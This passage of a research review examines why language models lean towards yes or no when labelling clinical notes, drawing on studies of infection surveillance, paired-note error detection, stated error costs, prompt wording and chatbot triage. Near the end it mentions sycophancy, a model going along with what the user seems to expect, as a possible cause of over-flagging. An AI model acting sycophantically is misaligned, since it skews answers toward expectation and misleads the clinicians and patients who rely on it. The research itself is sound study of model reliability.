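In four of the five remaining false positives, the model mistook a skin bacterium, or one that enters the blood through a damaged gut lining, for a true pathogen. In one case it counted a temperature of 37.8°C with a fast heart rate as a fever, while the infection-control staff saw no definite symptoms under the surveillance rules. Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues point out that such answers were often clinically reasonable, even though they were false positives under those rules.

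### Related concepts and wrong dates

In the first Maryland hospital group, Goodman and colleagues' original prompt produced 21 false positives and two missed cases. Six false positives were people in retirement communities or independent living for older people. Three patients had only a recommendation to move to rehabilitation or assisted living, and three needed help with daily activities but had no facility mentioned in their notes. Two had stayed in addiction facilities or recovery homes. The prompt asked for a "best guess", which may have encouraged some of these inferences. One missed case involved an acronym, and the other involved an informal name for a local facility.

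Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026), in *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, found similar confusions on a much larger scale. Infection-control staff had identified 146 infections after 5,299 operations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, found all 146 but also flagged 1,576 other patients, so its precision was 8.5%. In a sample of 50 false positives, the model had often mistaken harmless collections of fluid for infection. It had also flagged ordinary wound discharge, even when the note described the fluid as bloody or serous (thin and clear). Other false positives were patients who had surgery to treat an infection they already had.

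Miranti and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "fluid collection" often appear near mentions of infection in the model's training data, but they did not test this. Missing context may also have contributed, because the tool had the notes but not the laboratory results or scans.

In the patients who had surgery for an existing infection, the infection was real but the model got the order of events wrong. *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities* (2026) reports a related problem with implanted heart devices. The model correctly identified all 50 uninfected patients and all 50 infections, but it gave the wrong date for seven of the infections or linked them to the wrong procedure. A yes-or-no score for infection alone would count those seven as correct.

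Words about feelings cause similar confusion. Kim, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing large language models for detecting symptoms of depression/anxiety*, tested six models on 39 difficult messages from patients with diabetes. In 25 of them, the patient used a word such as "worry" or "stress", but two psychiatrists saw no sign of depression or anxiety that needed follow-up. Four models had recall above 90%, and four had precision of only 43% to 58%. Flagging every message would have given a precision of 36%. DeepSeek R1 did much better, with an F1 of 0.84. The psychiatrists judged the models' reasoning logical and thorough, so a convincing explanation did little to help identify false positives.

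### Symptoms taken as a diagnosis

In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model trained on patients' notes would reveal their diagnoses. They had the model generate notes and GPT-5 judge whether each one disclosed a sensitive diagnosis, such as HIV or depression. To check GPT-5's judgments, a person who had not seen them labelled 300 of the generated notes.

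GPT-5 gave 51 positive verdicts, of which 19 (37%) were wrong, and it missed no positive cases. It cited only symptoms as evidence in 18 of the 51 verdicts, and 15 of those 18 were wrong, compared with four of the other 33.

The prompt explains much of this. Under its instructions, GPT-5 had to count symptoms and drugs attributed to the patient as positive evidence, and to answer "positive" if a reader could "reasonably guess" the diagnosis. The human reader counted a text as positive only if it asserted the diagnosis. The researchers therefore scored GPT-5 against a stricter definition than the one it was given, so its errors are poor evidence of a built-in tendency to answer "positive".

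The prompt also required GPT-5 to list quotations of diagnoses, symptoms and drugs separately, which made the weak verdicts, those based only on symptoms, easy to find. Discarding all symptom-only verdicts in the sample would have raised precision from 63% to 88% and lowered recall from 100% to 91%. Ronaghi and colleagues instead had a person review all 1,084 symptom-only verdicts in the full study, and the reviewer reversed 890 (82%) of them.

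In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026) studied urinary infections in hospital patients with catheters. They used GPT-4o to search the notes for symptoms, then applied fixed rules to determine whether each case met the official definition. Seven of the 41 false positives came from real symptoms with another cause, such as back pain from a fractured vertebra or heavy urine output caused by medication.

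### Negation, history and drugs

Hier and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown. On their 100 multiple sclerosis notes, GPT-5.2 gave 345 positive labels, of which 262 matched the reference. Precision was 76% and recall was 92%, with about 1.2 positive labels per true case. They then reviewed the 83 apparent false positives.

| Reason | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label probably correct | 45 | Took "spastic paraparesis" (stiff, weak legs) as weakness and spasticity |
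| Missed negation or resolved symptom | 16 | Took "no ataxia" as ataxia (poor coordination) |
| Weak inference | 12 | Took a place on a therapist's waiting list as a psychiatric symptom |
| History taken as current | 6 | Took "depression in past" as a current symptom |
| Inference from a drug | 4 | Took a prescription for baclofen, a muscle relaxant, as spasticity |

Of the 38 false positives that appear to be real errors, 16 involved negation or a symptom that had gone away. These are surprisingly basic errors for a model from late 2025, since much older software for searching notes checks for negation. A neurological examination lists many things that the doctor looked for and did not find, so the model has many chances to make such errors in these notes.

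### When the human label is wrong

In three of these studies, most apparent false positives were probably correct. The last column below shows what precision would be if every flag the reviewers later judged correct counted as a true positive.

| Study | Apparent false positives | Judged correct on review | Precision as scored | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman and colleagues, revised prompt at Johns Hopkins | 41 | 35 | 52% | 93% |
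| Hier and colleagues | 83 | 45 | 76% | 89% |
| Nordman and colleagues | 41 | 32 | 86% | 97% |

When a condition is rare, a few human errors can change precision greatly. The 35 mistaken labels at Johns Hopkins were 3% of the 1,067 notes, but the reviewers had found only 48 cases. Each note there had a single reader, a research assistant looking for what might be a passing mention in a long text. Expertise doesn't remove the problem, since trained infection-control staff set the labels in Nordman and colleagues' study. Hier and colleagues suggest that people checking a whole note for 17 findings at once get tired and overlook some.

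The corrected figures are probably too high, because the researchers reread only the notes on which the model and the human disagreed. Notes that both wrongly labelled positive still count as true positives, and cases that both missed still count as true negatives. Rereading only the disagreements can therefore raise measured precision but never lower it. The second reader also knows that the label is in dispute, and the model's answer may sway them, as it seems to have done in the NHS medication study.

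Goodman and colleagues left their published figures unadjusted because they had not reread the whole set. Hier and colleagues also kept their original scores, but Nordman and colleagues recalculated theirs and reported a recall of 93.3% and a specificity of 98.5%. The true precision in each study probably lies between the two columns. To narrow the range, reviewers would also have to reread a random sample of the notes where the model and the human agreed, without seeing either answer.

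There is some reason to believe the second reading at Johns Hopkins. It would put the prevalence at 7.6%, almost the same as the 7.5% in the other hospital group, where two people had cross-checked some of their labels. However, the Johns Hopkins patients had all been in intensive care, so the two groups might not have had the same prevalence. The second reading would also mean that the first readers missed 35 of 81 residents of care facilities, which seems like a lot.

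Errors in the reference diagnoses can also make a model look better than it is. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study, GPT-5 produced the reference diagnoses for the real patients. A person checked 186 positive labels that rested only on symptoms and found that 118 (63%) were wrong. If a model made the same errors, its answers would have been scored as correct.

### Changing what the model reads

A correction that raises both recall and specificity has improved discrimination. If it raises one and lowers the other, it may only have moved the operating point.

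Rodriguez-Nava and colleagues raised both by adding facts, while Nordman and colleagues did so by removing text. Nordman's team compared several ways of giving notes to GPT-4o, using 919 possible infections, of which 291 were real. All versions below also used temperatures and other symptoms from the nursing charts, except the first, which used temperatures alone.

| What GPT-4o read | Recall | Specificity |
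|---|---|---|
| Nothing (recorded fever only) | 77.7% | 97.1% |
| Full notes | 88.7% | 86.5% |
| Excerpts around symptom terms | 90.0% | 93.5% |
| Excerpts from a similarity search | 83.9% | 93.8% |

For the third version, software found terms related to the symptoms and kept 150 words on either side. Compared with full notes, this cut false positives from about 85 to 41 and found about four more infections. The similarity search, which picked the passages closest in meaning to each symptom, removed as many false positives but missed more infections, the danger of omission that Roberts and colleagues warned about.

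The two studies are compatible. The Stanford notes were too few to contain the deciding facts, while the full notes in the urinary study contained them among much irrelevant text. Giving the model the relevant passages seems to help, whether that makes the input longer or shorter.

Dividing up the text can also help. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of interviews that clinicians use to identify people at high risk of psychosis. Software split each transcript into 15 symptom areas, and a language model summarised each part. The researchers trained BERT models, an older and smaller type of language model, on labelled interviews to assign the final label. With ClinicalBERT, a version for medical text, splitting and summarising lowered recall from 96% to 93% but raised specificity from 40% to 81%. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks people by risk, rose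 from 0.90 to 0.97.

The ordinary BERT model's AUC, by contrast, hardly changed, rising from 0.94 to 0.95, while its specificity rose from about 48% to 87% and its recall fell from 98% to 92%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from a shift in the operating point, and a stricter cutoff on the original version might have achieved much of it. Splitting was the most useful step, since by itself it raised specificity to about 68% with almost no loss of recall. Summarising by itself lowered specificity to about 40%.

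The comparison is flawed because the split and unsplit versions appear to have been tested on different sets of transcripts. The published percentages fit a set of 174 transcripts, 48 of them from healthy people, for the unsplit versions, and a set of 171, with 31 from healthy people, for the split versions. The gain in ClinicalBERT's specificity is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. The interviews also follow a fixed order of questions, which makes them much easier to split than ordinary clinical notes.

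### Tighter definitions and fixed rules

After reviewing the errors in the first hospital group, Goodman and colleagues rewrote their prompt to spell out what did and did not count as a care facility. When they tried the new prompt on the Johns Hopkins notes, specificity rose from 93% to 96%, precision rose from 40% to 52%, and recall fell from 96% to 94%. False positives fell from about 69 to 41, and the model missed one more case.

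Only about one in 29 of the flags the new prompt removed was counted as correct, which is an excellent trade if the count is accurate. But nobody reread the roughly 28 removed flags that were counted as false positives. Some may have been correct, since the reviewers later decided that most of the remaining 41 were. In that case the new prompt lost more true cases than the figures show. The results also don't show whether the new definition improved discrimination or only made the model stricter.

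A clearer question did help the model tell the labels apart in Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language in Clinical Notes*. The task was to decide whether a fragment of a note was stigmatising, favourable or neutral towards the patient. When the prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B about the fragment as a whole, precision was 42% and recall 39%, averaged over the three labels. Naming the word in question in the prompt raised precision to 76% and recall to 81%.

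Hier and colleagues compared short and long definitions on ten notes and found almost identical precision (61.7% and 61.2%), but higher recall with the short ones. This suggests that more detail does not always help, though ten notes are too few to be sure. They also propose a rule against inferring a symptom from a drug, but this could remove at most four of their 83 apparent false positives. Reviewing errors is useful partly because researchers can see how much a new instruction could achieve.

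Another option is to have the model extract facts and a fixed rule make the diagnosis. Ketchem, Vurgun and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, tried both this and direct diagnosis by the model for eosinophilic esophagitis, an allergic inflammation of the gullet. The diagnosis normally requires symptoms and a minimum count of certain white blood cells in a biopsy. When GPT-4 Turbo made the diagnosis itself, it tended to under-diagnose, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%. When it extracted the symptoms and cell counts for a fixed rule, precision was 93% and recall 81%.

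In the test group of 100 patients, the rule found two more true cases and added two false positives. This mainly shifted the operating point, this time towards yes. A single doctor set the reference labels, so these small differences could partly reflect labelling errors.

### Worked examples in the prompt

A prompt can include a few labelled cases for the model to imitate. Kim, Ma and colleagues tried this with two to 12 messages, each with a psychiatrist's reasoning. Their main test set had 606 messages, about half of them positive. The examples raised precision and lowered recall in all three models they tested this way. F1 improved only for Gemini Pro 1.5, from 0.87 to 0.89. For the two Llama models, the examples mostly traded recall for precision, much as the stricter prompts did for scans in the San Francisco emergency study.

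The main test set was poorly suited to testing ways to reduce false positives. Its negative messages contained no words linked to depression or anxiety and came from patients without either diagnosis, so little in them could confuse the models. False positives were common on the 39 difficult messages, but the researchers gave the models no worked examples when testing those.

Landi and colleagues had better results with software that searched for the best combination of instructions and examples to put in the prompt. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's precision from 76% to 84% and its recall from 81% to 85%. Since both rose, the new prompt seems to have improved discrimination, though the instructions may have contributed as much as the examples.

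### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a model further on labelled examples of the task. Landi and colleagues fine-tuned GatorTron, a clinical language model with 345 million parameters, on about 600 fragments of obstetric notes from a New York hospital. On other fragments from the same hospital, it reached 95% precision and 97% recall. The best prompt for Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 200 times larger, reached 84% precision and 85% recall. Fine-tuning therefore discriminated better than prompting, at least on notes from the same hospital.

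Much of that advantage disappeared on notes from other specialties at a Boston hospital. GatorTron's precision fell to 65% and its recall to 68%, while the prompted Llama model scored 57% and 68%. A small fine-tuned Llama model that had done almost as well as GatorTron fell to 60% precision and 54% recall, so its recall was now lower than that of the larger, prompted Llama model.

This is partly because the same word can mean different things in different departments. In the obstetric notes, "difficult" described a delivery and was neutral. In the Boston notes, it described a patient who had trouble giving his medical history, and the clinicians labelled it stigmatising. A hospital that wants the precision of a fine-tuned model therefore needs labelled notes from the departments that will use it.

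## Controlled experiments on why models lean towards yes

Two clinical notes usually differ in hundreds of ways, so the cause of a false positive is rarely clear from past records. An experiment can change one thing, such as a sentence in the note or a phrase in the prompt, and keep the rest fixed. Two teams did this with medical data in 2026, and others have done it with legal texts, logic questions and moral dilemmas. Some models leaned towards yes and others towards no, and the same model could lean either way depending on the question.

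### Pairs of notes that differ by one sentence

In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) asked 15 models whether clinical notes contained a medical error. Each faulty note had a correct version that differed by one sentence. The faulty note might, for example, name the wrong bacterium as the cause of an infection. The models read each note separately. A "yes" here flags an error in the note rather than a diagnosis, but a bias towards yes causes false alarms in both tasks.

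The 15 models were open-weight, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the four test sets were in English, one was in Chinese and one was in Japanese.

For each pair, a model can judge both notes correctly, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong. The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which it judges both notes correctly. Tossing a coin for each note would give an expected rate of 25% (0.5 × 0.5). A model that flags every note scores zero, because it wrongly flags the correct note in each pair.

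Thirteen of the 15 models averaged less than 25%. The best, Qwen 3 32B, reached 28.0%. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, flagged 94% of the faulty notes but cleared only 7% of the correct ones, and its both-correct rate was 4.6%. Zhang and Beheshti also ran GPT-5 mini on one of the English sets, where it scored 42%, compared with 24% for the best open-weight model.

The 25% baseline makes the weaker models look worse than they were. A coin gives different answers to the two notes in half of all pairs, but a model that reads two nearly identical notes will usually give the same answer twice. It is more informative to look at the pairs where the answers differed. Recall counts the pairs in which the model flagged the faulty note, and the false-positive rate counts those in which it flagged the correct note. Pairs with both notes flagged are in both counts, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted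 from the other:

both correct − both wrong = recall + specificity − 1

This gives a rough both-wrong rate for each model from the published averages.

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Both correct | Both wrong (approx.) | Correct when the answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69% | 51% | 28% | 7% | 80% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61% | 56% | 23% | 6% | 80% |
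| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 51% | 20% | 5% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 21% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 7% | 5% | 3% | 59% |

MedGemma 27B and Llama 3.1 70B scored below the 25% expected from coin flips, mainly because in most pairs they gave both notes the same answer despite the changed sentence. When their two answers differed, they were right about four times in five, so they had some ability to recognise errors. Gemma 3 4B had almost no such ability.

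#### Why F1 rewarded the lean

Zhang and Beheshti compared flag rates with scores across the 60 combinations of model and test set. The flag rate correlated at +0.85 with F1 and −0.49 with the both-correct rate. When about half the notes are faulty, flagging more notes raises recall while precision stays near 50%, so F1 rises towards the 0.67 a model would get by always answering yes. The both-correct rate can't exceed the lower of recall and specificity, so it falls as specificity falls.

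On the larger English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the three lowest both-correct rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. On the smaller one, two of the top three models by F1 were also in the top three by both-correct rate, so a high F1 doesn't always go with a low both-correct rate.

#### Right sentence, wrong verdict

The prompt required each model to quote any suspected error before giving its verdict. On the larger English set, when a model flagged both notes of a pair, its quotation from the faulty note matched the faulty sentence about 70% of the time, compared with 13% for a sentence picked at random. In 38% of these pairs, the model quoted the relevant sentence from both notes and marked both versions as wrong, failing to distinguish the correct version from the faulty one.

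This may show less understanding than it seems to. The altered sentence usually contains a diagnosis, a drug or an organism, and Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge that models may quote it simply because it stands out. The order of the output may also have contributed, because a model that has just copied out a suspect sentence is probably more likely to answer yes. The researchers did not test the reverse order.

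### How language and prompt changed the flag rate

Eight of the 15 models switched between over-flagging, balance and under-flagging depending on the test set. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 43% of the Chinese notes and 85% of the Japanese ones. The average flag rate across all models was 58% in Chinese, 71% in Japanese, and 67% and 79% on the two English sets.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of language, although Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the bias depends on it. The two English sets differ by 12 percentage points, almost as much as the Chinese set differs from the average of the others. The sets also contained different cases, and 64% of the Japanese notes had an error, compared with about half in the other sets. A cleaner test would use the same notes translated into each language.

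The evidence on prompts is much stronger because both prompts were tested on the same notes. One told the model to review the text as a skilled doctor. The other told it to be a conservative reviewer, flag only significant errors that the text clearly supported, and prefer "no error" when the note was ambiguous. The table gives results for the larger English set, with the models set to choose the most likely word at each step. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so 50% is no better than guessing.

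| Model | Flag rate, neutral prompt | Flag rate, conservative prompt | Balanced accuracy, neutral | Balanced accuracy, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 86% | 14% | 53% | 51% |
| MedGemma 27B | 75% | 14% | 60% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 19% | 59% | 57% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 50% | 11% | 64% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80% | 44% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 99% | 89% | 51% | 53% |

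A few sentences of instruction turned several models from heavy over-flagging to heavy under-flagging, but did little to help them distinguish faulty notes from sound ones. With the conservative prompt, MedGemma 27B raised about 162 fewer false alarms but also lost about 202 correct flags. Correct flags made up 55% of those removed, close to the 52% of all notes that were faulty, so the prompt removed flags almost at random.

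Two models were exceptions. On the other English set, Llama 3.1 70B's both-correct rate ranged from 9% to 45% across two prompts and two ways of choosing words. It had flagged nearly everything with the neutral prompt, and flagging less revealed whatever ability it had. Gemma 3 4B hardly responded to the instruction.

### Telling a model what mistakes cost

Liu and colleagues also tested whether language models respond sensibly when a prompt states how costly each kind of error is. They used the same 768 women as in their test without stated costs, in which all four models leaned towards HIGH. The results of that first test differed between the models:

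| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall expected from an AUC of 0.83 | Cost ratio that would justify this point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 51% | 92% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 53% | 92% | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 62% | 95% | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 72% | 97% | 10 |

The last two columns are estimates that assume that scores follow bell curves of equal spread in women with and without diabetes. They suggest that the models over-predicted because their cutoff for answering yes was low, not because they ranked patients badly. Liu and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. These classifiers ranked the women by risk with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional statistical models do on these data. The models' own answers are close to what a classifier of that quality would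 give with a very low cutoff. A middle cutoff would have given recall and specificity of about 75% each.

The cost ratio is how many false alarms would have to be as bad as one miss for the operating point to be the best available. It comes from the slope formula for the best operating point, given that about 35% of the women in the dataset had diabetes. Ratios of 5 to 10 could be reasonable for a screening test. A person who weighed false alarms against misses in this way might choose the same operating points, but this doesn't mean that the models did so.

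The label may explain much of the lean towards yes. The researchers asked the model whether a woman's risk was high or low, but scored its answer against whether she had diabetes. A woman with a 30% chance of developing diabetes within five years is at high risk by most standards, but she will probably not develop it in that time. A model that correctly labelled every such woman high risk would produce many false positives under this scoring.

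#### The mirror test

The researchers then added a sentence stating how bad one kind of error was relative to the other. They used 11 ratios: both errors equally bad, misses 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as bad as false alarms, and false alarms 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 times as bad as misses. By the threshold formula, a model should answer HIGH above a 5% risk when a miss is 20 times as bad, and only above a 95% risk when a false alarm is 20 times as bad.

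Telling the models that false positives were as bad as misses moved all four towards LOW. The median odds of a HIGH answer fell by 22% to 68%, as we would expect if the models had treated misses as worse by default. But Liu and colleagues did not report a control with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so merely mentioning false positives may have been enough to cause the shift.

The mirror test checks whether a model applies the number in the cost sentence to the correct error. When the cost of a miss rises from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm, the odds of HIGH should go up. When the cost of a false alarm rises from 2 to 20 times that of a miss, the odds should go down. A model passes if most patients' scores move the right way in both cases. Four models and three wordings of the cost sentence gave 12 tests, of which only two were passes. The table shows both passes and three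 of the failures, with the average change in the log-odds of HIGH.

| Model and wording | Misses become costlier (should rise) | False alarms become costlier (should fall) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | +0.71 | −0.24 | Pass |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | +0.46 | −0.67 | Pass |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | +0.27 | +0.27 | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 70B, second paraphrase | −0.14 | −0.22 | Fail |
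| Qwen 2.5 32B, second paraphrase | −1.45 | +0.08 | Fail |

In nine of the ten failures, the average score moved the same way on both sides. Those models seem to have responded to the larger number without linking it to the right error. In the tenth, Qwen 2.5 32B's average score moved the wrong way on both sides. The second paraphrase described a missed diagnosis as a given number of times "more serious than an unnecessary alert". As that number grew, the model became less likely to answer HIGH for 766 of the 768 women.

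The count of two passes depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. When Liu and colleagues compared 10 times with 2 times, Llama 3.1 70B moved most patients the right way under all three wordings, though one majority was very narrow. The largest model therefore responded to the ratios to some extent, but neither small model passed the main test with any wording. A model could also pass by moving its answers in the right direction without moving them far enough.

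These results cover a narrow range of models and test conditions. The models were given eight measurements per woman, not a clinical note, and had to answer in one word without reasoning first. All four models date from 2024, and none has more than about 70 billion parameters. Larger and newer models may handle stated costs much better.

### Studies that find a lean towards no

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, for the same tendency, using questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two named options, such as "valid" or "void", and other versions turned the first option into a yes-or-no question.

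In English, the yes-or-no form made all five models reject the first option more often, with increases of 31% to 203%. In German and Polish the changes followed no consistent pattern, so here too a lean found in one language did not carry over to others.

Braun's counts suggest that the models lean towards rejecting the statement in both forms of the question, even when that means answering yes. He concludes instead that they favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. But when asked "do you disagree that ...?", all five models said no less often than consistency required. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had chosen the first option 2,915 times in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have answered "no, I don't disagree" 2,915 times. It answered no only 1,390 times. In a clinical prompt, a tendency to reject the statement would cause under-prediction.

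Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, tested four models on general-knowledge and medical research questions. They asked each question once in a yes-or-no format and once as a choice between two written-out options. For each format, they measured how much more accurate the models were when the correct answer was no than when it was yes. The difference was larger in the yes-or-no format, so the format itself pushed the models towards no.

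The lean was strongest when a model lacked the knowledge to answer. Supplying a relevant passage or allowing "I don't know" generally reduced it, while asking the model to reason step by step tended to increase it. A clinical prompt normally includes the relevant passage, which is the patient's note. That may be why the lean is weaker in clinical work, but it can't explain a lean in the other direction.

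A larger comparison found no consistent lean towards yes or no across models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models questions such as whether somebody who "must" be at a party will probably be there. Fifteen models were more accurate when the right answer was yes, and 14 when it was no. Only nine did better than chance on both kinds of question. DeepSeek-R1 14B leaned heavily towards yes, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini leaned moderately towards no. The researchers switched off or minimised reasoning in the open-weight models where they could, so those models might do better in normal use.

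Llama 3.2 3B leaned towards no in this study and towards yes in the paired-note study, so a fixed preference for either answer can't explain both results. It correctly answered 77% of the logic questions whose answer was no and 25% of those whose answer was yes. In the paired-note study, it flagged 94% of the clinical notes in the larger English set.

Hasan and colleagues also found that a small change in wording could reverse the lean. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered yes 23.5% of the time when asked "is it incorrect that ...?" and 84.5% of the time when asked "is it not correct that ...?". The two questions are logically equivalent, but in conversation the second often invites agreement, so the model may have read it as many people would.

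### Separating the word, its position and the verdict

A model that answers yes may be favouring the word "yes", the option printed first, or the verdict that the word expresses. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these three biases in an experiment with ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials.

Huang asked whether the model approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. A model with a settled view should answer yes to one and no to the other. The lean is the extent to which it favours the same word both times, from −1 for always no to +1 for always yes. Each question appeared with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. If d₁ and d₂ are the leans in these two versions, then

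preference for the word = (d₁ + d₂) / 2

preference for the first position = (d₁ − d₂) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. The word component was −0.70 and the position component was −0.21, which implies that d₂ was −0.49. Most of the lean was therefore a preference for the word "no" in either position, and the rest was a preference for the option listed last.

To separate the verdict from the words yes and no, Huang replaced them with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for which verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, showed almost no lean in the ordinary yes-or-no test (−0.08). With neutral labels, it preferred the affirmative verdict (+0.42), meaning that it tended to accept whatever the question proposed. An opposing effect presumably hid this preference when the labels were yes and no. More reasoning reduced the preference to +0.22.

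A hospital could run the same experiment on clinical notes by asking both whether pneumonia is present and whether it is absent, with letters as the answer options. If a model tended to agree both times, its lean would come from the wording of the question rather than from evidence about pneumonia in the note. The moral dilemmas can't show whether this happens in clinical work, because they have no agreed answers, while a clinical note usually contains facts that decide the matter.

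### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

A stress test of ChatGPT Health found dangerous under-prediction. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. The tool underrated 52% of emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and impending respiratory failure. For these cases, it recommended evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. It did recognise classic emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

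The same tool also gave 65% of non-urgent cases too urgent a rating, but did well on cases of intermediate urgency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Its ratings were therefore too close to the middle of the scale. If they were converted into yes-or-no labels, the tool would seem to lean towards no on "needs emergency care" and towards yes on "needs to see a doctor soon".

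Random errors alone would move some ratings toward the middle, since nobody can rate an emergency too high or a non-urgent case too low. But they would also affect the middle categories, where the tool was much more accurate.

In some cases the tool's advice did not match its explanation. Digital Health Insights describes a patient with signs of early respiratory failure. The tool identified the danger in its written analysis but advised waiting. With the paired notes, models also reached the wrong conclusion after quoting the right sentence, but their error was a false alarm rather than a missed danger.

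Newer chatbots made far fewer of these errors in two other tests, though the cases were different. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4.7% of 150 responses to respiratory questions and too high in 5.3%. The figures were 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT rated urgency too low in 10.0% of 90 responses and too high in 7.8%, while the figures were 22.2% and 11.1% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. ChatGPT's errors were close to balanced in both tests, while the weaker chatbots erred more towards false reassurance.

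### The evidence for each proposed cause

#### Question wording

Prompt wording has the best evidence on clinical text, because researchers changed it while keeping the notes the same. The conservative prompt in the paired-note study changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which instruction mattered. The effect is easier to attribute in Williams and colleagues' emergency study, where adding one sentence to the prompt removed many of GPT-4-turbo's unnecessary admissions. Wording also determines what counts as a yes, as with the vague label "high risk" in the diabetes study.

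But these experiments don't explain why a model leans towards yes or no when asked a plainly worded question.

#### Weak evidence in the case

A lean has most room to act when the evidence is weak. Huang fitted a formula for this. Let θ be the model's view of an action, measured separately on a rating scale from −1 to 1. Let m be the strength of the lean and s a measure of how gradually the answers change as the view changes. The probability of endorsing the action is then

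1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

with plus when the lean favours endorsement and minus when it opposes it. Suppose m is 0.2 and s is 0.3. If the model has no view (θ = 0), the lean moves the probability from 34% to 66%. If it is strongly in favour (θ = 1), the probability moves only from 93.5% to 98%.

Song and colleagues found that missing knowledge strengthens the pull towards no, which fits the same pattern. Small models also fit it, since they were generally less precise at labelling diagnoses and tended to give nearly everyone the same answer. If the pattern holds for clinical notes, false positives caused by a lean should cluster in ambiguous notes. None of these experiments measured that, and weak evidence would in any case explain only how much a lean matters, not whether it is towards yes or no.

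#### Label priors

A label prior is a model's tendency to produce a particular answer before it has read any evidence. It can arise, for example, because one answer appears more often than the other in the model's training text. Hasan and colleagues describe a method that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021 for measuring and removing this tendency. The user runs the prompt with an empty or meaningless input to get a baseline probability for each answer, then divides the probabilities for real inputs by those baselines.

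Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 with a blank note and 0.80 with a real one. Dividing each answer's probability with the real note by its probability with the blank note gives 0.80/0.70 = 1.14 for yes and 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 for no. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.63 and 0.37, so the answer is still yes, but by a much smaller margin. The corrected answer is yes only when the original probability is above 0.70, so the method is equivalent to raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70.

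Researchers have shown that label priors exist and that removing them can improve accuracy on general tasks. There is less reason to think that a bias towards the word "yes" drives over-prediction in medicine. Williams and colleagues' models answered with 1 or 0, and swapping the labels made little difference. The models in the diabetes study answered HIGH or LOW. Both sets of models over-predicted without writing "yes". They could still have a prior for "HIGH" or "1", and running them on blank notes would be a simple way to check.

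#### Unstated costs

The default operating points that Liu and colleagues found could arise because models assume that a miss is worse than a false alarm when the prompt gives no costs. If so, a stated cost should replace the assumed one, but most combinations of model and wording did not even move in the right direction. The shift towards LOW when the prompt stated equal costs is the best evidence that an assumed cost plays some part.

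#### Training for caution or agreement

Developers train chatbots on human judgements of which answers are better. People may prefer chatbots that advise seeing a doctor or that agree with them, and either preference could lead to too many positive labels. Zhang and Beheshti name sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what the user seems to expect, as one possible cause of over-prediction. Asking whether a note contains an error may imply that it does.

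This is still conjecture, because none of these studies compared a model before and after such training. The closest evidence comes from models with extra medical training. In four of five comparisons in the paired-note study, the medical model had lower recall and higher specificity than a similar general model. For instance, MedGemma 4B flagged 66.5% of faulty notes and cleared 38.6% of correct ones, while Gemma 3 4B flagged 94.2% and cleared 7.2%. Training can therefore shift the balance between recall and specificity considerably, but the comparisons don't show which part of the training did so, and the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

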